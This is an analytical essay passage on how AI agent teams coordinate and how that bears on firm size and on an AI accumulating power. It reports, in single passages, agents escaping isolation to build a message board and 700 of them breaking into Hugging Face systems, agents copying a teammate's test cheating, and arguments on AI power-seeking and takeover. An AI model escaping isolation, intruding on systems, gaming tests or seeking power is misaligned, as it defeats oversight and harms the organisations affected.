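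With 1,000 tokens, single agents answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best type of team, the debaters, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens the gap almost disappeared, at 42.6% for single agents and 42.3% for the best teams. Teams were ahead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. Debating helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, raising its score with 5,000 tokens from 42% to 47%. But a single agent got most of that gain, scoring 45.5%, when told to consider different readings of the question before answering.

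Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. If one agent reads a document and writes a message about it, the message cannot contain more information about the right answer than the document did. So an agent that has the document and makes perfect use of it can do at least as well as one that has only the message.

Real models don't read perfectly, so the researchers tested what happens when reading gets harder. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in Qwen3-30B's material with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team that worked in steps. When they replaced 70%, the team was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic hurt both, but the single agent stayed ahead.

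All of this material fit into one agent's context. The 20 million tokens of daily reports from 10,000 copies would not, so an owner of that size needs a team whether or not messages lose information. The comparison also leaves out time. A team may finish much sooner than a single agent that uses the same number of tokens, because its members write at the same time.

### The part that cannot be shared

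How much time a team can save depends on how much of the work its members can do at the same time. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, and 90 of those hours can be divided among several workers, while the other 10 cannot. Five workers would need 18 hours for the divisible work and 10 for the rest, so they would finish in 28 hours, about 3.6 times as fast as one worker. Adding more workers could never bring the total below 10 hours.

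Computer engineers call this *Amdahl's law*. If *p* is the fraction of the work that can be shared and *s* is the number of workers, the speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of work that can be divided | 5 workers | 1,000 workers | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times as fast | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 5.0 | 500 | 1,000 |

A thousand workers are therefore of little use unless nearly all the work can be divided. The law also overstates the gain from adding workers, since it assumes that dividing the work and combining the results takes no time.

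In March 2026, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested the law in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, using teams of one to five agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each team had twenty small programming tasks. In the easiest version, eighteen were independent of one another, and in the hardest, sixteen were interdependent. As the law predicts, teams saved the most time in the easiest version and almost none in the hardest. Even in the easiest version, teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the speedup that the law allows.

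Results depended heavily on who divided the work. Teams were typically 1.36 times as fast as one agent when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents chose their own. Agents overwrote each other's files, or started on a function before a teammate had written the part it relied on. Self-organised teams typically failed 19 tests along the way, compared with four for teams with fixed assignments. Their one advantage was that agents spent less time waiting for the slowest teammate, because a fast agent could pick up work that a slow one had not reached.

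On the interdependent tasks, teams with fixed assignments also used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 13% faster. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

Fixed assignments may be harder to arrange in a business. Mieczkowski and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, so they knew which ones depended on which. The head of a company often learns that one project depends on another, such as a new warehouse on new software, only when both are late.

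Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but an owner who buys another shop adds both work and a copy to do it. The work that copies cannot share then limits the owner only if it grows with the number of shops. If the copy in charge had to spend one minute a day on each shop, it could handle at most 1,440 shops, the number of minutes in a day, unless it divided that work too.

In a November 2026 study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications, all using the Chinese model Kimi K2 Turbo. On most of the applications, the number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose again in larger teams, which might seem to show that the best team is quite small. The "mythical man-month" comes from a 1975 book by the software engineer Frederick Brooks, who argued that adding people to a late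 project makes it later. One reason is that the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 28 pairs among eight people to 496 among 32.

Tokens per agent is a poor measure of a team, however. If one agent needed 100,000 tokens to build an online shop and eight agents needed 400,000 between them, the number per agent would halve while the total quadrupled. These figures are invented, but total tokens did rise in the experiment with every increase in team size. The test of different team sizes supports Brooks's point that larger teams put more work into coordination, but it didn't measure the quality of the applications, so an owner couldn't use it to choose a team size.

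### Copies that make the same mistakes

An owner might add copies to get a second opinion rather than to save time. This works only if the opinions are to some degree independent. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, proposed in June 2026 a formula for how many of a team's N agents are really adding something. The name refers to Max Ringelmann, a French engineer who found over a century ago that people pulling on a rope together each pull less hard than they would alone. In the formula, N agents are worth

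N / (1 + (N − 1) × c × N^(−β))

independent ones. The product c × N^(−β) is the overlap between the agents' answers, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always identical. The parameter *c* sets the general level of this overlap, and *β* describes how quickly it falls as the team grows. If β is zero, the overlap stays the same however many agents join, and the team can never be worth more than 1/c independent agents. With c = 0.5, for example, ten agents are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2. If β is between zero and one, extra agents always add something, but less and less.

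Most of the tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. On difficult arithmetic problems, c was 0.57 and β was 0.014 for agents that saw and discussed one another's answers. For a team of thirty, the overlap is then 0.57 × 30^(−0.014), or about 0.54, and the team is worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.54), or about 1.8 agents. For agents that reconsidered only their own answers, c was 0.34 and β was 0.252, so a team of thirty is worth about 5.8. If the formula held far beyond the thirty agents tested, a thousand would be worth about 1.9 with discussion and 17 without.

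The higher figures are less impressive than they look, because the formula here measures how varied the answers are, and wrong answers to a sum can vary widely. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured which agents were right and which were wrong on the same problem, every team hit a fixed ceiling, with or without discussion. Scores on these problems rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% when agents could revise their answers, but reconsidering alone helped slightly more than seeing what others had written, so discussion didn't add to the gain.

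A low value isn't always a bad sign. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, were worth 1.02 agents on a set of multiple-choice questions. A single copy got 87% of these right, so the copies agreed largely because they were correct. But they would probably also agree on wrong answers to many of the other 13%.

Copies with the same weights learned from the same data and tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI's copies are deciding whether to buy various companies, and each copy is wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote among eleven copies would be wrong only about 1% of the time. Now suppose that on 15% of the decisions all eleven miss the same thing and are wrong together, and that on the rest each copy slips up independently about 6% of the time. Each copy is still wrong 20% of the time. The vote removes nearly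 all the independent slips, but it is still wrong on 15% of decisions, and adding a thousand more copies wouldn't change that.

In this example, a unanimous decision is right about 74% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy's decision. All eleven copies agree on every decision in the blind spot, but on only about half of the others, because at least one copy makes a mistake of its own on the rest. Real blind spots are unlikely to be as clear-cut, and a lone dissenter may just have made a mistake. Still, agreement among copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people with different training and experience.

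Voting did work on the Towers of Hanoi, where the copies' mistakes were mostly independent. An owner can't count on that independence for harder questions, and copies that read each other's work can also pick up habits such as cheating. Better models may not solve the problem. On the same three sets of questions, c was higher for Qwen's 32-billion-weight model than for its seven-billion-weight model, meaning the larger model's copies were more alike.

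Mixing different models helps somewhat. Teams with equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models raised the ceiling on the arithmetic problems from about 1.8 independent agents to 2.9. Giving copies different information may also help. But when Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models under a coordinator, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model.

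Mixing models could also bring back the principal–agent problem, because other models may not share an AI owner's goals. Relying more on its own copies reduces the risk of disloyalty but increases the risk that they all make the same mistake. A firm with 10,000 human buyers will have some who overpay for land and some who miss bargains. If 10,000 copies all overestimate the value of land near airports, their errors won't cancel out.

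### From sixteen agents to a thousand

Controlled studies have mostly used small teams on short tasks. Anthropic's large projects are closer in size to a firm, but they are demonstrations rather than experiments. None had a single agent attempt the same job under the same conditions.

In February 2026, Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a machine. Over nearly 2,000 sessions and for $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. No copy was in charge. *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler* describes how a copy claimed a task by creating a file named after the task, so that the others would leave it alone. Some copies came to work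 mainly on fixing bugs, while others removed duplicated code or made the compiler faster.

This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to build Linux, which was effectively a single test. All sixteen hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini restored progress without making the agents more capable. He had an existing compiler handle most of the files in each attempt, which split up the task so that different agents worked on different bugs.

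In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in 129 pages that leave out many steps an expert can fill in. Dozens of copies of an internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, rewrote the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They took 11 days in August and used about six billion output tokens, and a researcher occasionally told them which part to do next. The result contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas, according to Anthropic's technical report.

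In several earlier attempts that failed, the agents made some progress, then lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. Prove2Me maps all the statements to prove and how they depend on one another, so agents can see at any time which are ready to work on. It stores each proof separately from its statement, so agents can work in parallel without waiting for one another's files to compile. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia research group, adds that agents can search the existing results in ordinary language and reuse them. The failed and successful attempts all used copies of Claude with the same overall goal, and differed mainly in how the work was organised.

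A much larger team repeated the proof in November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model. The team finished in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it. The lead divided up the work, and the agents claimed tasks and left notes in an ordinary shared database.

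| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal, roughly like Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Direction | Occasional instructions from a researcher | One lead agent, with automatic reminders of the time left |
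| Coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database and code repository |

The ninefold difference in speed between a few dozen agents and a thousand can't be credited to team size alone, because the larger team also had a newer model, different tools, a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. The token counts give a rough idea of how much these differences could matter. The November team needed a third as many tokens, which alone would make the work three times as fast, and it wrote about three times as many tokens per hour. Only the higher writing rate follows directly from having more agents, and it is a modest gain for a team probably more than ten times as large. Many helpers may have spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for work. The lower token count may reflect the better model, the head start, better organisation, or all of these.

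To measure the effect of team size, Anthropic could run the same model with the same tools and starting material in teams of 10, 100 and 1,000, several times each. It tried teams of 100 on a single shared machine, but had to stop or restart more than half of those runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving every agent its own virtual machine solved this, so the limit came from the shared machine rather than the agents' ability to coordinate.

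The November run is still good evidence that a thousand copies can work on one project without falling into confusion. It also suggests that newer models need less help to organise themselves, since the earlier agents failed without a purpose-built platform. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of turns to very small teams. For a team of a thousand, it would predict about 400 turns per agent for each task, compared with seven for an agent working alone. A shared database avoids most of this talk because agents can look up what they need instead of asking each other.

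### Why a proof suits a large team

A proof is unusually easy to split into independent tasks. Once the team has agreed on the exact statement of a lemma, one agent can prove it while another uses it in a later argument, and neither has to follow the other's progress. Lean then checks the proof. If a hundred copies share a mistaken idea about a lemma, Lean rejects all hundred attempts, so the mistake wastes computing time but doesn't get into the result.

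Automatic checking also makes it worthwhile to try things that usually fail. If each attempt at a lemma has an independent 1% chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one correct proof, and Lean will identify it. If a company asked 500 copies for a business plan and 1% of the plans were excellent, it would have about five excellent plans but no quick way to tell which they were.

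A firm also has to revisit its decisions when conditions change, whereas a proved lemma stays proved. The firm's decisions affect one another in ways that nobody has written down. Anthropic observes that coordination becomes much harder when agents depend on each other, and that large software projects develop more such dependencies as they grow. Businesses probably do too. A discount in one shop may take customers from another, and closing a factory may make the remaining ones more valuable.

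Some business work can be checked automatically, as a proof can. Copies can test software, check that accounts balance, or compare the lengths of two delivery routes, and an owner could probably use very large teams for these tasks. The work of running a thousand unrelated shops is also easy to divide among copies, even though nobody can check each decision automatically. Large teams are likely to help least with choices that involve the whole firm and take years to prove right or wrong, such as which industry to enter.

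## Would better coordination produce one very large owner or many small ones?

Teams of AI agents still achieve less than their members could, though the gap may shrink as models improve. Better coordination would make a large organisation easier to run, but it would also help small organisations work together without merging, so its effect on firm size is not obvious.

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind concentrate on what happens inside firms. They model people and copies of an AI forming firms that compete for customers, and ask how large the firms become as the AI improves.

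### Competence and coordination

The model separates two kinds of ability. *Competence* is skill at the work itself, such as writing code, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. *Coordination* is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the main example, a firm with m workers, competence L and average coordination y produces this much per worker:

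L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly in small firms and then levels off at about 5.75. The last factor combines what workers gain by building on their colleagues' work with what they lose by splitting their attention among more colleagues. If y is below 1, the losses outweigh the gains, and this factor falls as the firm grows. Output per worker is then highest at a size of

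m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1

The table shows what the formulas imply for workers with a competence of 1.

| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per worker at the best size | Output per worker in a firm of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.97 | about 57 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 1.01 | no limit | – | 6.6 |

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence at the work itself. In the example, an AI that coordinates about as well as the average person does best in firms of about seven copies, and this size stays the same even if the AI is better than every human at the work.

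In one example, a firm's competence depends mostly on its weaker skill. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8, as does a writer with the opposite scores, but a firm with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 3 at each task would be more competent than either specialist alone but less competent than the mixed firm. Adding a coordinator, who scores only 1 at each task but 0.97 at coordination, to a firm of six specialists raises its output from about 83 to 91.

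Improvements in an AI's coordination can be self-reinforcing if the AI already coordinates better than people do. A larger firm benefits more from good coordinators, so it replaces people with copies of the AI. This raises the firm's average coordination, which makes further growth worthwhile. Suppose people score 0.75 on coordination and copies score 0.95. The best firm size is about 11 with equal numbers of each, 18 if copies make up 80% of the firm, and 34 if they make up all of it.

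When coordination is good, a firm can grow far beyond the best size with little loss of output per worker. With coordination at 0.99, a firm of a million produces only 7% less per worker than a firm of 174, the best size. At 0.75, it produces 93% less than a firm of six. An owner with good coordination and another reason to merge its firms, such as cheaper materials, might accept the 7% loss. The owner could also keep the firms separate. A million copies would fill about 5,750 firms of 174, and the model doesn't require those firms to have different owners.

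### Above the threshold

If y is exactly 1, the gains from colleagues and the losses from divided attention cancel out. If y is above 1, every extra copy makes the others more productive, however many there already are, so no size is too large. Imas et al. call an AI with y above 1 *supercooperative*.

Removing the usual obstacles to coordination might not be enough to pass this threshold. Loyal copies with perfect communication could stop getting in one another's way, but that alone would only raise y to 1. To raise it further, they have to keep making one another more productive. Imas and colleagues suggest that shared knowledge could have this effect. If one copy finds a way to keep vegetables fresh for longer, a million copies can use it. But independent firms can also sell such discoveries or imitate one another's, and then the gain does not depend on belonging to one firm.

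Imas and colleagues prove that, as a market becomes very large, an industry with AI below the threshold grows by adding more firms of limited size, and each firm's share of output shrinks towards zero. They also prove that if the AI is above the threshold, almost all output comes from firms as large as the market itself. The cost of producing a quantity Q in one very large AI firm grows only in proportion to Q^(1/y), so dividing production between several firms costs more.

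The extra cost of splitting production among several firms depends on how far the AI is above the threshold. Splitting output equally among ten very large firms raises total cost by about 23% if y is 1.1, but by only 2.3% if y is 1.01. The jump to a single firm is therefore abrupt only in a market of unlimited size. In a real market, an AI just above the threshold would give the largest firm a small advantage, which transport costs or a rival's better product could easily outweigh.

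Small markets can keep several firms even if the AI is well above the threshold, because a firm can meet all the demand before it is large enough to gain much from its size. In one market in the example, buyers want at most 200 units. Eight or nine copies with a competence of 5 and coordination just above 1 could supply all of them, and so few copies gain little from working together. In the equilibrium that Imas and colleagues calculate for a supercooperative AI, human specialists supply part of this market through their own small firms, because they cost less than copies. There are too few specialists to supply the whole market, so a firm of people and copies supplies the rest.

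Beyond the threshold, firms eventually shrink if we measure them by their number of copies. Suppose a firm whose copies have a competence of 1 can sell ten million units. It needs about 1.5 million copies if y is 1.01, 470,000 if y is 1.1, and 160,000 if y is 1.2. As y rises, the firm supplies the same market with fewer copies, so counting workers would make the economy appear to become less concentrated.

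### What the model assumes

The model represents coordination as a single number, which it does not derive from context length, message speed or the goals that copies share. It therefore shows what would follow if an AI passed the threshold, but gives no evidence that any AI can. Imas and colleagues say that whether one can is an empirical question.

They also assume that firms can rent any number of copies at a fixed price. A firm that wanted most of the world's copies would probably drive up the price of chips and electricity. Imas and colleagues list capacity limits, regulation, competition between AI providers and rigid supply contracts as things that would probably prevent a single giant firm in practice.

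The model also assumes that an outsider can always offer to replace the existing firms with a cheaper arrangement, and this threat keeps every firm's profit at zero. Even the giant firm that serves nearly the whole market only covers its costs. A real firm that had driven out its rivals could probably raise its prices, at least for a while, so the model may understate how much wealth an AI that owned such a firm would collect.

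Current AI teams appear to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that y lies between 0.48 and 0.68. If so, a thousand copies working together would produce only about 28 to 110 times as much as one copy, and the best team in the main example would have two to four members. This fits many of the small team experiments but seems inconsistent with Anthropic's thousand-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because the estimate doesn't include the benefit of finishing sooner, as Imas and colleagues acknowledge.

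A team's output can also be low because its members are coordinating on something else. Imas and colleagues describe security tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They could evidently organise themselves in large numbers, but in the model, coordination counts only if it raises the firm's output.

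### Decisions that AI cannot speed up

In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, Farach (2026) considers how many people one manager can supervise as AI takes over routine coordination. In the February 2026 version, this number could grow without limit. A September revision added a *floor*, a part of the work of supervising each person that AI cannot reduce.

The floor stands for decisions at points where the work could go in quite different directions and nobody can cheaply try them all first. In a newsroom, AI can draft routine reports, but an editor still has to decide whether to publish a contested story. The share of a manager's time that each subordinate takes up is

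c = f + (c₀ − f)/(1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share without AI, f is the floor, K is the amount of AI the firm uses for coordination, and γ is how effective it is. The manager can supervise 1/c people. As K grows, c falls towards f, so the span of control rises towards 1/f but never passes it.

Suppose that without AI, each subordinate takes up 20% of a manager's time, so the manager can supervise five people. AI can reduce the routine part, which is 18% of the manager's time per subordinate, but the other 2% is a floor. If AI cuts the routine part to a tenth, the manager can supervise 26 people. If AI cuts it to a thousandth, the manager can supervise just under 50, and no further improvement in the AI can raise that number past 50. With no floor, the same two reductions would let the manager supervise 50 and 5,000 people.

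Only work that increases with the number of subordinates limits how many people a manager can supervise with AI's help. A manager who spends half of every day preparing a report for the board can supervise half as many people as before, but AI can still raise that number without limit if there is no minimum amount of time that each subordinate requires.

A limit on each manager's span does not limit the size of the firm, because the firm can hire more managers. With a span of 50, a million workers need about 20,400 managers in four levels. Managers then make up about 2% of the workforce, and the percentage would be nearly the same for a billion workers. The limit on span therefore adds a roughly constant expense per worker more than a diseconomy of scale, though messages may still lose information at each level. It would cap the firm at 50 units if one person or one copy of the AI had to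 make all the managers' decisions, for example because the law required a particular human to approve them.

Farach assumes the floor and does not measure it. He cites a benchmark in which AI models chose between directions in software and research projects. They were right 62% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% of the time when it emerged after much more work. These results show that some choices are hard to make early, but they don't measure how much of a manager's time those choices take. Training also improved one model's accuracy on software choices by 18 percentage points. Farach notes that a choice stops being part of the floor if copies can try several directions in parallel using few resources. Copies could compare web page designs this way, but not sites for a dam, because they would have to build a dam at each site.

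### When dealing with outsiders gets cheaper too

Coase noticed that the telephone made it easier to deal with other firms as well as to run one's own. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting in markets, and so to shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy. An agent could ask hundreds of suppliers for a price, negotiate with all of them at once and then check that the winner delivers. If buying becomes cheaper and nothing else changes, firms will buy more and shrink.

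Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict smaller firms, but only in some industries. They disclose a conflict of interest, having founded a company that builds software for businesses using AI agents. Their argument begins with the cost of connecting suppliers. Maintaining a separate arrangement between every pair of 1,000 suppliers would take 499,500 arrangements, whereas a common standard would require only one connection per supplier, or 1,000 in total.

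Somebody still has to check the results. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

b·k^γ + d·q·k²

The first term covers checks on one supplier at a time. It grows slowly if the same tests work for many suppliers, which makes γ less than 1. The second covers checks that the suppliers' work fits together, and q is the fraction of suppliers for which this matters. If b and d are both 1 and γ is 0.5, checking ten suppliers separately costs about 3. If half of them also have to fit together, the cost rises by 50. Small independent firms can therefore share a task cheaply if it divides into separate parts, but not if everything has to match. (An AI's own copies would find the second kind of task harder too.)

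Klein and Wieczorek accept that AI also makes large firms easier to run. They expect this effect to dominate in logistics and manufacturing, where the relevant knowledge is fairly stable, and firms there to grow. In law, medicine and software, knowledge changes quickly, and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. They expect firms in those fields to break up into many tiny specialists and a few huge companies that connect the specialists with customers.

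This argument is weaker for an owner with very large holdings. If an AI owned 500 companies, one group of copies could track changes in the law for all of them, spreading the cost as widely as an outside law firm would. Klein and Wieczorek also argue that a market replaces poor performers quickly, while politics and career worries slow this down inside a firm, but copies with a shared goal would have no careers to protect. A large owner might still be slow to update tightly connected systems, since a change to one could break another.

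How AI changes firm size depends on whether it reduces the costs of organising transactions inside the firm more than the cost of buying on the market. In the example based on Coase, the firm organised 800 transactions itself before buying on the market became cheaper. If AI cuts both the inside costs and the market cost by 90%, the firm still organises 800. If it cuts the inside costs by 99% and the market cost by 90%, the firm organises 9,800. If it cuts the inside costs by 90% and the market cost by 99%, the firm organises none, because even the first transaction is cheaper to buy.

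For an AI staffed by its own copies, the costs of coordinating internally may fall further than the costs of dealing with outside suppliers. Faster searching and writing would reduce both. But outside suppliers still have their own interests, and Shahidi and colleagues expect some to hide their real prices more cleverly as buyers get better agents, whereas copies with a shared goal would have no reason to hide prices from one another. Shahidi and colleagues also warn of congestion in markets, such as employers receiving so many AI-written applications that they struggle to choose. An ordinary company that rents the same AI as its suppliers would have less of an internal advantage. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect AI to favour larger firms, but because it makes local knowledge easier to move to headquarters.

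Shared resources may also favour a single decision-maker. In simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, one agent acting for everyone did better than a separate agent for each person. But one agent could handle those settings alone, so the results are weak evidence about an owner whose affairs are too large for any single copy. The separate agents also improved when they had a leader, which suggests that they did not have to merge to do better.

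Early evidence on firms is mixed. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which start-ups built around AI employed 25% fewer people than comparable firms, whereas American firms that hired AI specialists in the 2010s mostly grew. A firm with fewer employees may also run thousands of copies of an AI, so Imas and colleagues recommend that statisticians count both employees and copies, since otherwise an economy of very large AI firms could look like an economy of small ones.

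Ownership could become more concentrated even if firms shrink. An AI could own 10,000 small companies that buy from one another through ordinary contracts, and cheaper contracts would make this arrangement work better.

### Large firms and shared mistakes

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the obstacles that stop human firms from growing seem "intrinsic" to humans but not to AI. People cannot put everything they know into words, and most dislike work, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and need not shirk. (Koh also co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, so the two works are not fully independent.) Fast exchange helps less than they suggest, because an AI copy that receives 10,000 reports still cannot fit them all into its context.

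Hadfield and Koh describe two ways AI could make firms larger. Copies of an AI produce data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve all its copies, so the firm with the most copies may improve fastest. AI could also make it cheaper for a firm to maintain many different skills. In an earlier model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, falling costs of this kind can cause a sudden shift from an economy of many specialised firms to one with a few large firms spread over many industries.

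Hadfield and Koh leave several questions open, including whether AI agents can cooperate when their instructions don't cover a situation. People in firms rely on informal understandings, which they honour partly because they expect to go on working together. An agent trained to serve as many customers as possible may have no reason to help a colleague who is serving none. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents would need records of past behaviour, or something like money, to repay such favours. Copies of an agent would need these less if they really shared one goal, but they might still need a way to tell which favour was worth more.

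Independent firms that all rent the same AI model can share a blind spot, just as copies working for one owner can. Hadfield and Koh mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. Having many small owners protects an economy from this kind of mistake only if they don't all rely on the same AI.

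Hadfield and Koh also caution that a large firm need not have market power, meaning the ability to keep prices high, and that market power need not harm consumers. A firm that operates in fifty industries may face strong rivals in every one.

### Would a single owner know when it was failing?

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern Branwen asks why firms plan internally if planning works as badly as the usual defence of markets claims, and why better computers keep making larger plans possible. Branwen's answer is that many systems improve themselves on more than one level. A firm's managers plan quickly, using whatever measures of success they have, and the market slowly tests the result. If the managers' measures are wrong, the firm loses money and eventually fails. If one owner held everything, it could still plan, but no market would test its plans.

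A single owner would still have some measures of success. A company that sells shoes depends on customers to find out whether its shoes are any good, but an AI that wants as many telescopes as possible can simply count them. It would find it harder to judge whether it could have made more with the same resources, since nobody else would be making telescopes for comparison.

An AI owner could create its own comparisons by having two divisions make steel in different ways and closing the one that used more coal and labour. Human firms often do this badly because managers defend their divisions, but copies of an AI that shared a goal would have no reason to. The copies might still share a blind spot. If they all assumed that steel needs a blast furnace, the comparison would only find the better blast furnace, while an outside rival might have tried something else.

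Internal measures can also go wrong without anyone noticing. In Vaid's experiments, most agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, because their goal had become passing the test instead of doing the work. In a market, customers who received faulty programs would stop buying them. A sole owner would have to discover the faults by using the programs itself. It could find faults in software quite quickly this way, but perhaps not faults in a bridge.

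Branwen's argument is therefore a good reason to expect waste in an economy with one owner, but it hardly applies to an owner who is one of many. An AI that owned a tenth of the economy would face outside prices and rivals everywhere. These would gradually become a weaker test of its decisions as its share grew. If it bought 90% of all steel, the price of steel would mostly reflect its own decisions.

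An AI that understood this could also choose not to own everything. Farmers test a fertiliser by leaving a strip of the field untreated, and an owner could leave a few independent steelmakers in business to see whether they did better. It would need enough of these steelmakers, running on different AI models, for at least one to try something its own copies would not.

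## Do coordination costs weaken the case that a capable AI would accumulate power?

An AI that left a few steelmakers independent would do so to learn from them. Coordination costs might give it a more general reason to limit its holdings, because once those holdings pass some size, a new asset costs more to run than it brings in. How much this weakens the case that an AI would accumulate power depends on what the AI can do with assets it can't run well and what it wants them for.

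### Past the best size

Let h be the number of assets an AI holds, V(h) the value it gets from running them for a year, and C(h) the cost of coordinating them. The net value, V(h) − C(h), is largest when one more asset would add as much to the cost as to the value. In an earlier example, each asset yielded $100 a year, and each new asset cost one cent more to coordinate than the one before. V(h) is 100h dollars and C(h) is about 0.005h² dollars, so the net value peaks at $500,000 with 10,000 assets.

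The table shows the AI's yearly income from holdings of different sizes, ignoring what it paid for them.

| Assets held | If it must run them all | If it can leave some idle | If it can pay others $40 to run an asset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $375,000 | $375,000 | $380,000 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $680,000 |
| 20,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $1,280,000 |
| 30,000 | −$1,500,000 | $500,000 | $1,880,000 |

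An AI that has to run everything it owns earns nothing from 20,000 assets and loses money on 30,000. But if it can shut assets down for free, it will run 10,000 and shut down the rest. Its income is then the highest value of V(k) − C(k) for any number of running assets k up to its total holdings h, and this cannot fall as h grows. *A Prince, a Pauper, Power, Panama* (Singh, 2022) illustrates this with Mark Twain's story of a prince who swaps places with a pauper. The prince can put on rags without anyone's permission, but the pauper can't become a prince unless the prince allows it. The AI would do better still by selling its surplus assets at any price above zero.

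Delegation removes the limit on how many assets the AI can profitably hold. If outside managers charge $40 a year per asset, the AI does best to run 4,000 assets itself, because coordinating each additional one would cost it more than $40. It can hand any number of further assets to managers and still earn $60 on each.

But some assets cost money even when idle. A nuclear power station needs cooling after it shuts down, and a conquered city needs food. Suppose that nobody will buy or manage the AI's surplus assets, and that guarding an idle one costs $20 a year. An AI with 20,000 assets would then earn the most, $320,000 a year, by running 12,000 and guarding 8,000. It would earn more if it had only 10,000 assets, so it should turn down the other 10,000 even if they were free.

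Coordination costs may also fall over time. If better models cut the increase per asset from a cent to a tenth of a cent, the best size would rise from 10,000 assets to 100,000. An AI that expected this might buy land before its rivals did and leave the land idle until it could use it.

### Useful to have, expensive to get

An AI may not bother to acquire extra holdings, even if they would do no harm. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the money. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, since this would delay the delivery. Gallow adds that more options aren't always better, because choosing between them takes effort and other people may resent whoever has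 them.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes a similar point about taking over the universe. She says it might help her find romance, but would be so difficult and take so many resources that the idea is laughable. She accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an AI, and asks how much easier. Coordination costs would make it harder, but for an AI with modest goals, a takeover is probably not worth the effort even without them. They matter more for an AI that always wants more of something.

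Some people expect a superintelligent AI to find the costs of acquiring resources much lower than people do. Gallow is sceptical, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want, and we don't know what such an AI would want. This is a good reason for doubt about costs such as boredom or guilt, but a weaker one about coordination, which uses computing power and time that an AI with almost any ambitious goal could use for something else.

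Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that most goals favour seeking power. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so. He proves that if one position offers every possibility another does and some more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. This result rarely applies to real choices, most of which close off some possibilities while opening others. But in his model, absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for every agent, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

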